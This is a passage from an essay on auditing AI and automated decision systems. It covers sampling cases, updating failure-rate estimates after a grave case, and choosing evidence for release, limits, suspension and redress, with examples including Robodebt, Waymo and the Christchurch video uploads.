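Either way, the auditors know little about A. If they find no failures in 125 reviews, the failure rate could still be as high as 2.4% by the rule of three, which would mean about €1.1 million of harm. They need another source of evidence about A, such as complaints or an automated check on every refund. They also have to estimate the harm of each failure in euros, which is much harder for a wrongful arrest than for a refund. A customer who complains about a lost €50 should still get an answer, so the company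 has to handle complaints in addition to the 1,000 reviews.

### From indicators to cases and back

The allocation example uses system-level estimates to choose cases. What reviewers learn from those cases should then change the estimates. A company or regulator could organise this as follows:

1. Choose indicators for each system, and for each one a level that will trigger an audit, such as a doubling of the failure rate in any group of users.
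2. When an indicator reaches that level, read cases from the affected group, along with a random sample from everywhere else.
3. Record the cause of each failure.
4. Fix the cause, search past decisions for the same fault and correct those as well.
5. Recalculate the system's failure rates and expected harm, and check whether the indicator has returned to normal.

Step 2 includes a random sample because an indicator can miss a new kind of failure, and a company can learn to game any indicator that triggers an audit. Step 3 is easy to skip. After the study of the veterans' appeals board, GAO, the US Congress's auditing agency, found that the board was still checking a random sample of drafts each month and tracking how its decisions fared in court. But the board had not fully assessed why the common errors occurred, so it knew less about how to prevent them.

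A single grave case should also reopen the assessment of the whole system if it is of a kind missing from the risk profile, or if the assessment made it look very unlikely. Klonick describes an example from 2019, when a terrorist livestreamed his attack on a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, on Facebook. The company removed the video relatively quickly and added its digital fingerprint to a database that automatically blocks copies. For days, people uploaded altered versions that got past the block. Facebook's staff chased these copies and eventually built a new method of detection. Fingerprints may have worked well against ordinary reposting, but this case revealed how they failed against people who were trying to evade them.

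How much a single case should change an assessment depends on how many uses came before it. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that a system causes a fatal failure only once in 10 million uses, and give a 10% probability to a rate of once in 100,000. The system then has one fatal failure in its first 100,000 uses. The chance of exactly one is about 1% at the lower rate and 37% at the higher rate, so the assessors' confidence in the lower rate should fall to

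$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.0099}{0.9 \times 0.0099 + 0.1 \times 0.368} \approx 19\%$$

If the system had instead had only one fatal failure in 10 million uses, the same kind of event would support the lower rate, because the higher rate would have produced about 100 such failures. Newspapers would probably report the two deaths in much the same way, so anyone deciding what a case implies about the system has to look up the number of uses first.

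A system can stay in use while its assessment is reopened, but the people responsible should have to explain in writing, by a set date, whether the case changes their risk estimate and why. In the Robodebt scheme, officials could reject a tribunal's reasoning and carry on because nothing obliged them to give such an explanation.

### Evidence for each decision

| Decision | Evidence about the system | Evidence from cases |
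|---|---|---|
| Release | Forecast failure rates and expected harm, with a margin for error | Known grave failures, each with a tested fix |
| Limits on use | Failure rates for each task and group of users | Causes, which show where else the fault could occur |
| Monitoring | Failures over time, together with the number of uses | A regular random sample and every grave case |
| Withdrawal | Harm compared with the threshold and with the likely replacement | A grave case whose cause may still be active |
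| Redress | A search for everyone the same fault affected | The person's own records and the reasons for the decision |

A developer deciding whether to release a model can use the errors in its past forecasts to set a safety margin. Suppose it will accept 20 failures per 100,000 replies and forecasts 12. If its earlier forecasts were sometimes too low by a factor of two, as several of OpenAI's were for GPT-5.4, the true rate could be 24, and the developer should add safeguards or start with a small group of users. It needs stronger evidence for a decision it can't reverse, such as releasing the model's weights, because it can switch off a model on its own servers but can't recall copies people have downloaded.

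Limiting the use of an AI system is often better than either allowing it fully or withdrawing it. When Waymo's cars were passing stopped school buses, withdrawing the whole fleet might have led to more injuries, if people had driven themselves instead. Keeping the cars away from school bus routes at the start and end of the school day would have dealt with the known fault and carried much less of that risk. To set such a limit, a regulator needs to know the cause and circumstances of the failures, which an overall crash rate doesn't show.

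Regulators shouldn't wait for a precise failure rate before suspending a system that may soon repeat a grave failure. If a fault harms 10 people a day, it will harm about 300 during a month of data collection. Regulators can lift a mistaken suspension, so suspending a system requires less evidence than banning it permanently. Before a permanent ban, they should also estimate how much harm the system's replacement would do.

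System-level evidence helps reviewers find people who may be due redress but didn't complain. If 12 people appeal against wrongful refusals and reviewers trace all 12 refusals to one fault, a search of the records might reveal another 388 with the same cause. This works only when reviewers can tell which decisions the fault changed. When they can't, as can happen in hiring, the employer could offer a new assessment, using a different method, to everyone it rejected for the affected positions.
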